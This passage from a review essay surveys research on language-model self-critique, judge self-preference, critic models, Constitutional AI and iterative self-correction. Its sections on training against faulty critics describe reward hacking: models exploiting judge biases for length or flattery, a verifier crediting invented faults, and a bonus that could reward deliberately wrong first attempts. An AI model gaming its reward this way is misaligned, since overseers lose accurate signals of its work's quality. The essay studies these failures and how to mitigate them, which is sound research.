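The paper's title is too strong for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which almost always succeeded. It is fair for most of the other models, even though these tasks only involve counting and placing words.

Feedback on a reasoning problem is harder to use, because the model has to understand an explanation and rebuild its argument. *Feedback Friction* (2025) tested this with targeted critiques from a model that had access to the correct answer. The models that received them sometimes still kept their wrong answers. The study ruled out the models' confidence, their familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as explanations, but did not find the mechanism. Changing how the models sampled their answers brought only modest gains. The critiques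 may be partly at fault, since a critic that knows the right answer may not explain the mistake usefully. The study suggests training the critic as well as the model that revises.

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested whether small models can explain their own mistakes. They ran eight models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on five sets of arithmetic and reasoning questions. When a model answered wrongly, it was shown its reasoning and the correct answer, and had to write a hint without revealing the answer. It then tried the question again with only the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 points.

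That gain is small for a test that gave a second try only to wrong answers, as the earlier experiments with an answer key did. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that fails with access to the correct answer would also fail without it. But the second attempt was made without the answer, and writing a hint that withholds the answer is harder than using the answer to correct one's own work. The result is better evidence that small models write poor hints than that they ignore good ones. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains, and many of them contained repetition or invented continuations of the problem.

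Models used feedback much better in Lee and colleagues' checklist experiment, probably because a model can see directly from a missing item what to add. When the feedback is a critique of an argument, the model still has to work out much of the revision itself.

### Whether a model favours its own work

A model that critiques its own work may favour it more than its quality justifies, a tendency called self-preference. A high rate of choosing its own answers is not enough to show self-preference, because a strong model's answers may often be the better ones.

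Researchers can avoid that problem by looking only at cases in which the judge's answer was worse. But a judge that could not answer a question may also be unable to recognise the right answer, and would then choose its own half the time by guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, correct for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. The better answer stays the same, so

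excess self-preference = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer).

The correction makes a large difference. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, Qwen2.5-0.5B gave its own worse answers an average probability of 49.8%. It gave other models' worse answers almost exactly the same, so it was guessing and had no preference for its own work. Gemma-2-9B gave its own worse answers 43.5%, which is much better evidence of bias because it was 22.9 points more than it gave other models' worse answers.

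Roytburg and colleagues applied the correction to four earlier studies, with 16 models and nine datasets. They report that uncertainty in the judge accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and that half of the experiments lost statistical significance. In their abstract, the 89.6% refers to a different quantity, so the exact share is doubtful. The judges were mostly older or small models. Within the Qwen2.5 family on AlpacaEval, the excess self-preference grew from 4.9 points at 7 billion parameters to 11.9 at 32 billion, so the bias may not disappear as judges improve.

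Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, also found that more capable models were not reliably less biased. They collected answers from 20 models to 100 questions and had GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro score each answer out of 10. They treated two answers as equal in quality if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points. For these pairs, they measured how often each judge chose its own answer, then subtracted a baseline from comparisons that did not include that judge's answers. The difference can show bias for or against the judge's own answers.

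The definition of equal quality is the weak point, because the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the largest gap allowed between answers counted as equal. Averaging their scores reduces that noise, and human groupings agreed with the automatic ones for 79.8% of pairs in a deliberately difficult sample. Some of the measured bias could still come from judges correctly choosing a slightly better answer. Asking judges to compare answers on separate qualities, instead of overall, reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%.

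Accepting a correction is a different task from choosing between two answers. Guey and Bougault looked for self-preference in revision by offering models edits that a program had confirmed as fixes. The model that wrote the draft judged each edit in the same conversation, and a model from another family judged the same edit in a new one. Over 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the valid fixes, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 percentage points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7), so there was no sign that models were more likely to reject valid fixes to their own drafts.

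Guey and Bougault acknowledge a flaw in the comparison. The author models' rejection rate stayed close to 15% in all four model families, while the outside models' rate ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%. A strict outside model makes the author look lenient by comparison and could hide some self-preference. The four models were also mid-tier, because frontier models made too few mistakes on these instructions. Guey and Bougault caution that the experiment could miss effects smaller than about 13 points.

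Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. The model reviewed an earlier verdict on two answers and looked for seven kinds of bias, such as a preference for longer answers or for answers with invented citations. One version of the prompt described the verdict as the model's own, and the other attributed the same verdict to an external model. After review, accuracy (or consistency, for bias towards the first answer listed) differed by at most 0.8 points between the two versions. This is good evidence that the label made little difference, but the model was reviewing a choice between two answers rather than a text it had just written. The prompt also left out the reasoning behind the verdict, and seeing that reasoning might have led the model to the same conclusion again.

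Together, these studies suggest that who wrote an answer matters more when a judge is comparing open-ended answers than when it is looking for a specific fault. They do not establish whether the same is true when frontier models revise long or open-ended work.

### Blind spots shared by author and critic

A critic can miss its own mistakes even if it does not favour its own work. If a model mistakes a sound in a recording for a dog's bark, it may well make the same mistake when it checks its answer. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, using 3,872 reasoning traces from six models that answer questions about audio. Critics marked each step as right or wrong, and the researchers compared each critic's scores on its own traces with its scores on traces from the other models.

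Four of the six models judged their own traces less accurately than those of other models, a pattern that Zhao and colleagues call self-blindness. The gap was largest for Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1, which were also the best critics of the six. Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemma-3n-E4B judged their own traces more accurately. A strong model's traces may contain subtler errors that any critic would find harder to catch, so the comparison doesn't prove that the models repeated their own mistakes when acting as critics. A better test is to give the same traces to several critics, including the model that wrote them, and see whether that model does worse than the rest.

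A test of this kind on robot control gave the opposite result. In *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled robots and stated what each action was meant to achieve. Several models, including GPT-6 Astra, then judged from camera images whether each action had succeeded. Human annotators had labelled 264 of the 400 test actions as failures. GPT-6 Astra misjudged 19 of these failures (7.2%) as successes, although the actions were its own. Claude Fable 5.2 misjudged 75, and the other general-purpose models in the comparison misjudged between 67 and 81.

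GPT-6 Astra may simply be a stricter judge. Its outcome accuracy of 79.25% means it made 83 errors in 400 judgements, and 19 of these were failures passed as successes. Claude Fable 5.2 made 87 errors, and 75 were failures passed as successes. The two models were about equally accurate but made very different mistakes. When the annotators re-examined the cases where GPT-6 Astra disagreed with them, they accepted most of its judgements, which raised agreement above 90%. Some of GPT-6 Astra's other 64 errors may therefore be human errors, although people may also defer to a critique they have just read.

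The robot experiment also shows how much a critic depends on knowing the author's aim. When Du, Kuang and colleagues withheld the stated purpose of each action, GPT-6 Astra's outcome accuracy fell from 79.25% to 25.25%, and it labelled most actions impossible to verify. A separate critic that receives only the finished output may lack information the author had, and adding a short note of the author's intention could help more than switching models.

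Specialised training does not guarantee a better critic either. Yin and colleagues compared self-review with feedback from an external 8-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to detect four kinds of bias in judges. They tested three judges on three kinds of bias outside that training. The external model's feedback lowered accuracy in five of the nine cases, while self-review raised it in all nine. The external model had been trained to detect bias towards the first answer listed, but its feedback on that bias still made all three judges less consistent. It was probably much weaker than the judges it advised, so the result is weak evidence about using a different model of equal strength.

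Self-review did poorly when wrong answers came with invented citations. Claude Opus 4.6 initially chose the wrong answer in 106 such cases, and self-review corrected only 28. The model often recognised that the citation was false but still concluded that bias had not affected its verdict. Yin and colleagues found that adding a warning about such citations to the first prompt corrected 62, more than either critic did.

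### Measuring whether a second model helps

A separate critic is worth paying for when it catches mistakes that the model that did the work would miss, without raising too many false alarms. Choosing a model from a different company, or one with similar overall accuracy, does not ensure this. Using Claude Fable 5.2 instead of GPT-6 Astra to judge Astra's robot actions would have let through almost four times as many failures at about the same price, roughly $26 for the 400 judgements.

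Using both models might still help if they miss different failures. Claude Fable 5.2 wrongly passed 28.4% of all the failures. If its misses were independent of GPT-6 Astra's, it would catch about 14 of the 19 failures that GPT-6 Astra let through. If it missed the same 19, the second check would double the cost without catching any more failures. The published totals are consistent with either case.

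A cheaper critic can also be a good choice. Du, Kuang and colleagues trained Muse-Glimmer-30B, a model with public weights, on 12,844 actions labelled by GPT-6 Astra. Its outcome accuracy reached 76.25%, and running it on the test set cost $0.79. It wrongly passed 34 failures, more than GPT-6 Astra but fewer than any other critic in the comparison. Because it learned from GPT-6 Astra's labels, it may miss some of the same errors, in which case it would work better as a substitute for that model than as a second check on its judgments.

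To choose a critic, a developer can have both the author model and a candidate critic review a sample of the author model's outputs whose correctness is already known. The developer then counts the faults that only the candidate catches and the sound outputs it rejects. Finally, the author model revises its outputs in response to each critic, because finding more faults does not help if the author model cannot fix them.

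## Training models to criticise and correct

Prompting a model for criticism doesn't change its weights, so the next request starts from the same point. Training can change the weights so that the model gives the better answer straight away or becomes a better critic. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example outputs, such as revised answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a program or another model gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A critic can supply examples for fine-tuning or rewards for reinforcement learning.

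### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used critique in both ways in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted an assistant that refuses harmful requests and explains why, without paying people to label harmful answers, so they wrote short principles instead, which they called a constitution.

The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model is then prompted to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal about its reply, and it writes that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When prompted to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, it advises against the idea. The system repeated this critique and revision four times for each of 182,831 requests,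 drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. People had written 42,496 of the requests to provoke bad answers, and a model generated the rest.

Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a fresh model on the original requests paired with the revised answers. They left out the critiques, so the model learned to give answers like the revised ones immediately. They also trained it on ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

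In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful request. Another model compared them using a principle, such as choosing what a wise, ethical and friendly person would be more likely to say. Its probabilities for the two options became the label, so a narrow preference counted for less than a strong one. A preference model was trained on these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and its score for each answer served as the reward. The method replaced human labels for harmlessness but still relied on them for helpfulness.

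Crowdworkers who talked to the models judged the resulting model less harmful than an assistant trained on human harmlessness labels. It also hardly ever gave evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". The comparison somewhat favoured this model, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one. The workers who produced the older human labels had simply picked the less harmful answer, which probably rewarded evasion. Part of the advantage may therefore come from a better-chosen goal rather than better labels.

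Bai and colleagues found that writing a critique before revising helped small models but made little difference for large ones. Their 52-billion-parameter model often wrote inaccurate or overstated criticisms, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than its first answers. Most of the improvement probably came from the instruction to remove harmful content. The researchers kept the critique step mainly because it might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

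### Critics that help people find faults

Constitutional AI depends on a model that can already recognise a harmful answer. For work that is hard to evaluate, such as long programs, a critic model could instead point out faults to a person who makes the final judgement. OpenAI ran two early experiments on this idea, both with models that have long been outdated.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to imitate critiques that people had written of short summaries. One summary said that a story about a king was set in a medieval kingdom. The critique pointed out that the setting was a video game, since the story ends by naming the king as "Minecraft Steve". People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who did not. The critiques also helped readers find the intended flaw 50% more often in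 summaries that other people had written to mislead. Some of the additional flaws were trivial, and there was no objective list of flaws to check them against.

A model may be able to detect that an answer is flawed without being able to describe the flaw. To measure this gap, Saunders and colleagues used each ability to choose between two answers to the same question. To test detection, they chose the answer that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. To test description, they had the model critique each answer, and a person judged whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. They then chose the answer with the less serious flaw. If the first method picks better answers than the second, the model's critiques are leaving out some of what it can detect.

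The models were better at noticing flaws than at stating them on summaries and SAT puzzles, but better at stating them on addition and a set of reading-comprehension questions. On summaries, the gap stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest, so there was no sign that larger models would close it. The gap could exist even if the model knows of no specific flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it could predict a flaw just by recognising the writing style of a labeller whose summaries are often poor.

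Imitating human critiques also limits a critic to the kinds of faults people write down. In the second experiment, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. To reward good critiques, they needed raters who could tell whether a critique had found a real bug. This is difficult when nobody knows what bugs a program contains, so they had contractors insert bugs.

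A contractor might take a correct version of the earlier function, change `range(n + 1)` to `range(n)`, and record that the total now leaves out n. The real bugs were subtler, since contractors were supposed to check that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three tries. The same contractor then ranked their own description of the bug alongside three model-written critiques. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT was trained to get high scores from it. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse, probably because raters agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to check them against.

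Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on programs with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's code. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program, though McAleese and colleagues accept that some people could surely do better. The 63% figure is more useful because inserted bugs resemble the critic's training data. But it covers only natural bugs that a person had already caught, and a critic would be most valuable on those that people miss.

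CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, less often than ChatGPT but more often than human reviewers. Longer critiques identified more real bugs but also more false ones, so McAleese and colleagues added a search that generates 28 candidate critiques and can favour longer or shorter ones. They did not know which balance between real and false bugs would be best for training. People who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted or edited them found about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones.

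The critic was useful outside programming too. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it objected to an answer, a second reviewer who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer had a substantial problem. Without critiques, second reviewers found such problems in only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the 24% covers only answers that the critic had picked out, and a convincing false objection can also sway a reviewer. About three quarters of the critic's objections did not reveal a substantial problem. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on critic-assisted ratings would write better code, which was the eventual aim.

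### A proof verifier and a check on its objections

Invented faults are also a problem when a critic supplies the reward directly. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes one solution, used in training a model to write mathematical proofs. A program can check a final number, but a proof can reach a true conclusion through bad reasoning. DeepSeek therefore trained a verifier to read proofs, list their faults, and score them 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw.

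Mathematicians scored sample proofs, and the verifier earned a higher reward the closer its score was to theirs. But if the experts gave a proof 0, the verifier could earn the full reward by also giving 0, even if the fault it described did not exist. To fix this, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier, also with expert labels, to check whether the reported faults are real and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an invented fault now reduced the reward. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier itself gave these ratings, so some of the improvement could reflect the verifier learning to produce analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly, rather than better criticism.

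The next step was to train a model to write proofs and assess them honestly. Before this training, it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found faults in them. Its new reward, provided that the output followed the required format, was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score × quality of its self-analysis).

Accuracy here is 1 minus the difference between the model's own score and the verifier's. If the written analysis is fully sound whenever the two scores agree, the extreme cases are as follows.

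| Proof | The model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 |
| Complete | 0 | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a fault earns more than hiding it, but repairing the fault before finishing earns much more.

As the proofs improved, experts took longer to find the errors, so Shao and colleagues replaced them with repeated automated checks. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, the meta-verifier checked the reported faults, and the proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported. If the meta-verifier confirmed no faults, the proof was labelled complete. This procedure supplied all the labels in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement. It would still label a flawed proof as complete if every analysis missed the same error.

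The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these final results, so the scores did not depend on the verifier. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The scores reflect both training and a very large search, so they don't show how much the trained critique contributed.

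### Training a model to correct its own answers

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that showing a model examples of wrong answers followed by right ones, the most obvious way to teach self-correction, hardly works. They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on several kinds of example and tested it on 500 problems from the MATH dataset, giving it no outside information before its second attempt. They also developed SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning instead. The recovery and harm rates below are calculated from their published counts.

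| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% | 24% |
| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12% | 35% | 25% |
| The same, plus right answers kept right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 6% | 4% | 58% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% | 62% |
| The same, plus right answers kept right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% | none |
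| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 15% | 2% | 86% |

Training only on successful corrections left the harm rate high, because every example showed an answer that needed changing. Adding examples of right answers that stayed right reduced the harm but also made the model less likely to correct errors. In one case, no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse", because the model learns to give its best first answer and barely edit it.

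Training also changes the mistakes a model makes. The training examples contain the original model's errors, but the trained model has to correct its own. In the experiment with paired answers, the model became better during training at correcting a fixed set of the original model's first attempts, but worse at correcting its own.

Reinforcement learning deals with this mismatch because the model practises on its current answers. But the model can still learn to repeat its first answer, since repeating a correct answer earns full reward for both attempts. When Kumar and colleagues tried standard reinforcement learning, both attempts improved, but the gap between them did not grow.

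SCoRe tries to prevent this in two stages. In stage one, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first attempts close to those of the original model. The model can then raise its reward only by revising better. In stage two, both attempts earn a reward, with an added bonus of

α × (second result − first result),

where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. With α = 2, correcting a wrong answer adds 2 points and spoiling a right one costs 2. Repeating an answer, right or wrong, adds nothing.

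A large α could encourage wrong first attempts, because a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + 2 = 3 points in total, while two right answers earn only 2. First-attempt accuracy on MATH rose from 52.6% to 60.0%, so any such effect was not strong there. Removing either stage one or the bonus roughly halved the gain from revision, from 4.4 percentage points to 2.2 and 2.6 respectively, although each difference amounts to only about ten problems.

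Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6 points. This is the difference between the original model's loss of 11.2 points on its second attempt and the SCoRe model's gain of 4.4. A fairer comparison is with a model trained by reinforcement learning that rewards a single attempt. That model scored 61.8% on its first try, and SCoRe's second try was 2.6 points better, or 13 problems out of 500. The benefit was larger on HumanEval's programming problems, where a version of Gemini 1.0 Pro trained with SCoRe rose from 52.4% on its first attempt to 64.6% on its second. Revision repaired 25 of the 164 programs and broke five.

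SCoRe also did better than plain majority voting when both produced 32 solutions per problem. Voting over 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while revising 16 solutions once each and then voting raised it by 10.5 points. SCoRe training requires problems whose answers a program can check, and Kumar and colleagues tried only one revision per answer.

### Learning where to redirect the reasoning

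*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (Jeon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes UPTURN, a newer method that leaves the reasoning model unchanged and trains only small networks around it. The method builds on the observation that a failed attempt often begins well, so the model may succeed if it goes back to a point before its reasoning went wrong.

A gate estimates whether an attempt is correct, and flags any attempt without a final answer. A second network chooses a paragraph break in each flagged attempt. The software deletes everything after the break, adds the message "Resolve this concisely." as if the user had sent it, and lets the model continue. To train the second network, Jeon and colleagues tried eight breaks in each failed attempt, generated eight continuations from each break, and rewarded the breaks that led to more correct answers. This second network has about 130,000 parameters and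 reads the text through a small language model whose weights stay fixed.

The message changed the course of the model's reasoning when the software sent it as a user message, but the same words had little effect when inserted into the reasoning itself. Even an empty user message helped. The learned breaks also worked better than random breaks or starting over.

Across four reasoning models and six sets of mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 55.3% with UPTURN. The baseline made 32 attempts per question, while UPTURN made 16 and revised the flagged ones once. This is not a true equal-budget comparison, because making more attempts does not raise their average accuracy, so the baseline gained nothing from its extra ones. When the gate chose one final answer per question, which is a more informative test, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0%.

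Much of that gain probably came from helping models finish within the token limit, which was 8,192 per attempt in the main tests. In a timing test on one set of competition problems, Qwen3-4B's ordinary attempts averaged about 7,700 tokens, so many must have hit the limit. When the limit was raised to about 16,000 tokens, UPTURN's advantage in average accuracy fell to roughly 5 points on two of the three models that Jeon and colleagues tested. At 24,000 it had disappeared on those two, while the third, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, still gained 7 points. UPTURN may be worth using when long answers are too expensive, but its results are much weaker evidence that models can learn to find their mistakes.

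The gate did little to protect correct answers. It flagged 79% of attempts, and revising every attempt gave almost the same average accuracy (55.2%), so the main benefit of revising selectively was saving computation.

Jeon and colleagues also compared UPTURN with SCoRe, but the comparison is hard to interpret. Qwen3-4B scored 85.0% on MATH500 before SCoRe training and 59.6% after it, even with twice the normal token limit. SCoRe may work poorly on current reasoning models, or their version may have needed better tuning.

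### Training against a faulty critic

If a critic makes a mistake while reviewing one answer, the damage usually ends there. In training, the same mistake earns a reward again and again, and the model learns to produce whatever the critic wrongly accepts. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum:

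score = true quality + bias + noise.

The bias might favour long answers, flattery, or assurances that the answer is correct. Training can raise the score by increasing the bias term while true quality stays the same or falls. In an early example, Bai and colleagues trained an assistant too long against their preference model, and it began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers to harmful requests.

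*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the damage in medicine and science. A verifier scored answers against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, and these scores were the reward. Judges who did not use the rubric then compared the trained models with the original ones. In medicine, overall quality on a seven-point scale fell by 2.26 points after training with a weak verifier and by 0.95 with a strong one. The best of the four main runs, in science with the strong verifier, won only 37.6% of comparisons with its starting model.

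The stronger verifier reduced the damage because it was less likely to credit an answer with something it lacked, but it could not fix gaps in the rubric. A model can include every item of medical advice in a rubric and still become less precise, less relevant and more long-winded if the rubric does not penalise those faults. The rubric therefore needs testing too.

Some of this testing can happen before training. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) examines which of a judge's known weaknesses a model exploits when trained against that judge, so that developers can screen judges in advance. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before reinforcement learning starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to exploit a fixed list. This method doesn't add requirements missing from the rubric, so it works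 best alongside a repaired rubric.

Fresh human labels help because a critic that was reliable on a model's early answers may fail on later ones, after the model has adapted to the critic's weaknesses. McAleese and colleagues dealt with a related problem by twice updating the critic that contractors used to test their inserted bugs. Shao and colleagues, however, dropped human labels in the last rounds of training, so the experts' grading of the contest proofs mattered more. Even a modest number of new labels can reveal a growing gap between the critic's scores and human judgments, if people label the model's latest outputs, including some that the critic scored highly.

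Developers also need a measure of quality that is not part of the reward. *Rubric Dropout* uses a separate judge for this and treats a widening gap between that judge's scores and the training reward as a sign of reward hacking. The paper acknowledges that the separate judge's errors may change as the model changes. If the training judge and the separate judge both give longer answers higher scores, for instance, both scores can rise while the answers get worse. A held-out test is safer when it works differently from the training critic, for example by running code or having experts grade a sample without seeing the critic's scores.

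## How many rounds of revision to run

The formula for a single revision also gives the result of repeating it. If the recovery rate, r, and the harm rate, h, stay the same in every round, then

next accuracy = current accuracy × (1 − h) + (1 − current accuracy) × r.

The first product is the share of answers that stay right, and the second is the share that become right. Accuracy stops changing at the break-even accuracy, r / (r + h). In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that accuracy moves toward this limit from above or below. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − r − h.

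Llama-3.1-8B's results on the 1,319 GSM8K problems illustrate this. Zhang measured only one revision, so every row after the first is calculated by assuming that the rates stay the same (r = 35%, h = 19%).

| Round | Accuracy before | Answers repaired | Answers spoiled | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (measured) | 17.4% | 381 | 44 | 43.0% |
| 2 | 43.0% | 263 | 108 | 54.7% |
| 3 | 54.7% | 209 | 138 | 60.1% |
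| 4 | 60.1% | 184 | 152 | 62.6% |
| 5 | 62.6% | 173 | 158 | 63.7% |

Accuracy here approaches a limit of 64.6%. Each round closes a little over half of the remaining gap, so the first round produces more than half of the gain from five rounds. The harm rate is constant, but later rounds turn more right answers wrong because they start with more right answers.

In theory, a better first draft would not raise the accuracy at which repeated revision settles. Yang and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B by setting its starting accuracy at six levels from 0% to 100%, and accuracy settled at the same value each time.

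Yang and colleagues also estimated r and h from a single revision and compared the predicted curve with five real rounds, for selected combinations of eight models and eight datasets. The curves matched well, though they judged this by looking at charts. Their prompt repeated the question and included only the latest answer. Nothing else carried over between rounds, which makes constant rates more likely. When they added "Are you sure?" to the prompt, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell round by round toward a limit below its starting score, so running more rounds with that prompt would not help.

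If a perfect verifier prevents right answers from being changed to wrong ones, as the answer key did in some early experiments, h is zero and the limit is 100%. With the same recovery rate of 35%, Llama-3.1-8B would exceed 90% after five rounds instead of reaching 64%.

### Why real loops depart from this curve

In practice, accuracy tends to level off sooner than the first round would suggest, because the easy errors get fixed first. Suppose a model has 100 wrong answers. In each round, it has a 60% chance of fixing each of the 50 easier ones and a 10% chance of fixing each of the 50 harder ones. The first round fixes about 35, leaving 20 easier errors and 45 harder ones. The second round fixes about 16 of those 65. The recovery rate has dropped from 35% to 25%, although the model is no worse at fixing any given error.

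The figures in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fit this account. Qwen2.5-3B started with 74% accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems, and its first revision had a recovery rate of 42% and a harm rate of 2%. If those rates had held, five rounds would have raised accuracy to about 94%, but it reached only 87.5%. Both rates are rough because the model had only about 52 wrong answers to repair.

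An image-editing agent shows a similar slowdown. In Dixit (2026), *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics*, one copy of Gemini planned edits such as blurring the smallest object, and another judged the results. About 62% of tasks succeeded on the first attempt, 70% by the second, 75% by the third and 79% by the fifth. The second attempt fixed 21% of the remaining failures, the third fixed 17%, and the fourth and fifth fixed an average of about 8% each. After a failure, the planner often just reworded its old plan, much as the models in the exact-length experiment of Jiang and colleagues resubmitted earlier drafts. The study is weak evidence because Dixit reports that 25–33% of failures were eventually corrected, while the published curve implies about 45%.

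If r and h are constant and r + h is below 1, accuracy moves in only one direction, so it can level off but can't rise and then fall. A peak therefore means that the overall rates changed between rounds, which can happen even if the model treats each question the same way every time. Suppose half the questions start at 20% accuracy with r = 0.6 and h = 0.1, and the other half start at 90% with r = 0.02 and h = 0.1. Over four rounds, average accuracy goes from 55% to 74%, 77%, 75% and 73%, because the first half improves quickly and then has little left to gain, while the second half keeps getting worse.

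The model's behaviour can also change, especially if the prompt includes all its earlier attempts. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) used such a prompt with six models for five rounds. Some questions were about what a pronoun referred to and others about common misconceptions, and they asked each in both open-ended and multiple-choice form. Open-ended answers improved in the first round or two, then accuracy levelled off or fell. Changes from right to wrong came to outnumber changes from wrong to right. The models rarely changed their multiple-choice answers, whether right or wrong.

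Rahmani and colleagues attribute the late losses to the models drifting away from the question. Spoiled answers would increase somewhat anyway as more answers became right, as in the table above. But if the rates of spoiling and repairing answers stay constant while accuracy rises toward its limit, spoiled answers never outnumber repaired ones, so something else must have changed. Drift is plausible, but Rahmani and colleagues did not test it against other explanations, and the models they used are now old.

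Repeated revision sometimes levels off instead of making answers worse. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Mao and colleagues repeatedly told a 7-billion-parameter model to avoid bias or toxic language. Its multiple-choice answers typically settled after one round, and its free text within six on average. The results may have held steady because any text without toxic content passes the test, so later revisions have few ways to make it fail. The stability also depended on the instruction. When Liu and colleagues inserted harmful instructions in rounds 2, 5 and 8, the model's internal activity immediately shifted back toward toxic content.

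A developer can find a sensible maximum number of rounds by running several on questions with known answers and counting how many wrong answers each round corrects and how many correct answers it makes wrong. The first round alone is not enough to predict the best number, because these rates may change in later rounds.

### Stopping when the verifier makes mistakes

With a fixed number of rounds, the system revises every answer the same number of times, even those that were right at the start. It can instead use a verifier to decide when to stop, but some of the verifier's verdicts will be wrong. Wu and colleagues propose VRR-Stop, a method that uses each verdict to update an estimate of the probability that the current answer is right. The system revises while this probability is below the break-even accuracy and stops once it is above.

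Suppose that an answer has a 0.6 probability of being right. The verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. Revision has a recovery rate of 0.35 and a harm rate of 0.10, so the break-even is 0.35 / 0.45, or about 0.78. If the verifier accepts the answer, the probability that it is right becomes

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.8.

This is just above the break-even, so the system stops. If the verifier rejects the answer, the probability becomes

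(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.3,

and the system revises. The revised answer has a 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.515 probability of being right. If the verifier accepts it, the probability rises only to 0.74, so the system revises again. A single acceptance was enough for the original answer but not for this one, because the system now starts from a lower probability. A second acceptance of the same version would raise it to 0.88 and end the loop.

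VRR-Stop collects eight verdicts from the verifier per round and treats them as independent. But a model that accepts a wrong answer because of a misunderstanding will probably accept it again. In the example, eight acceptances would raise the probability from 0.6 to over 0.999. If all eight repeated a single judgement, the probability should rise only to 0.8.

The method also needs good estimates of the four error and revision rates. Wu and colleagues measured r and h on up to 300 labelled pairs of answers, one from before a revision and one from after. They inferred the verifier's error rates from patterns in its votes, without labels.

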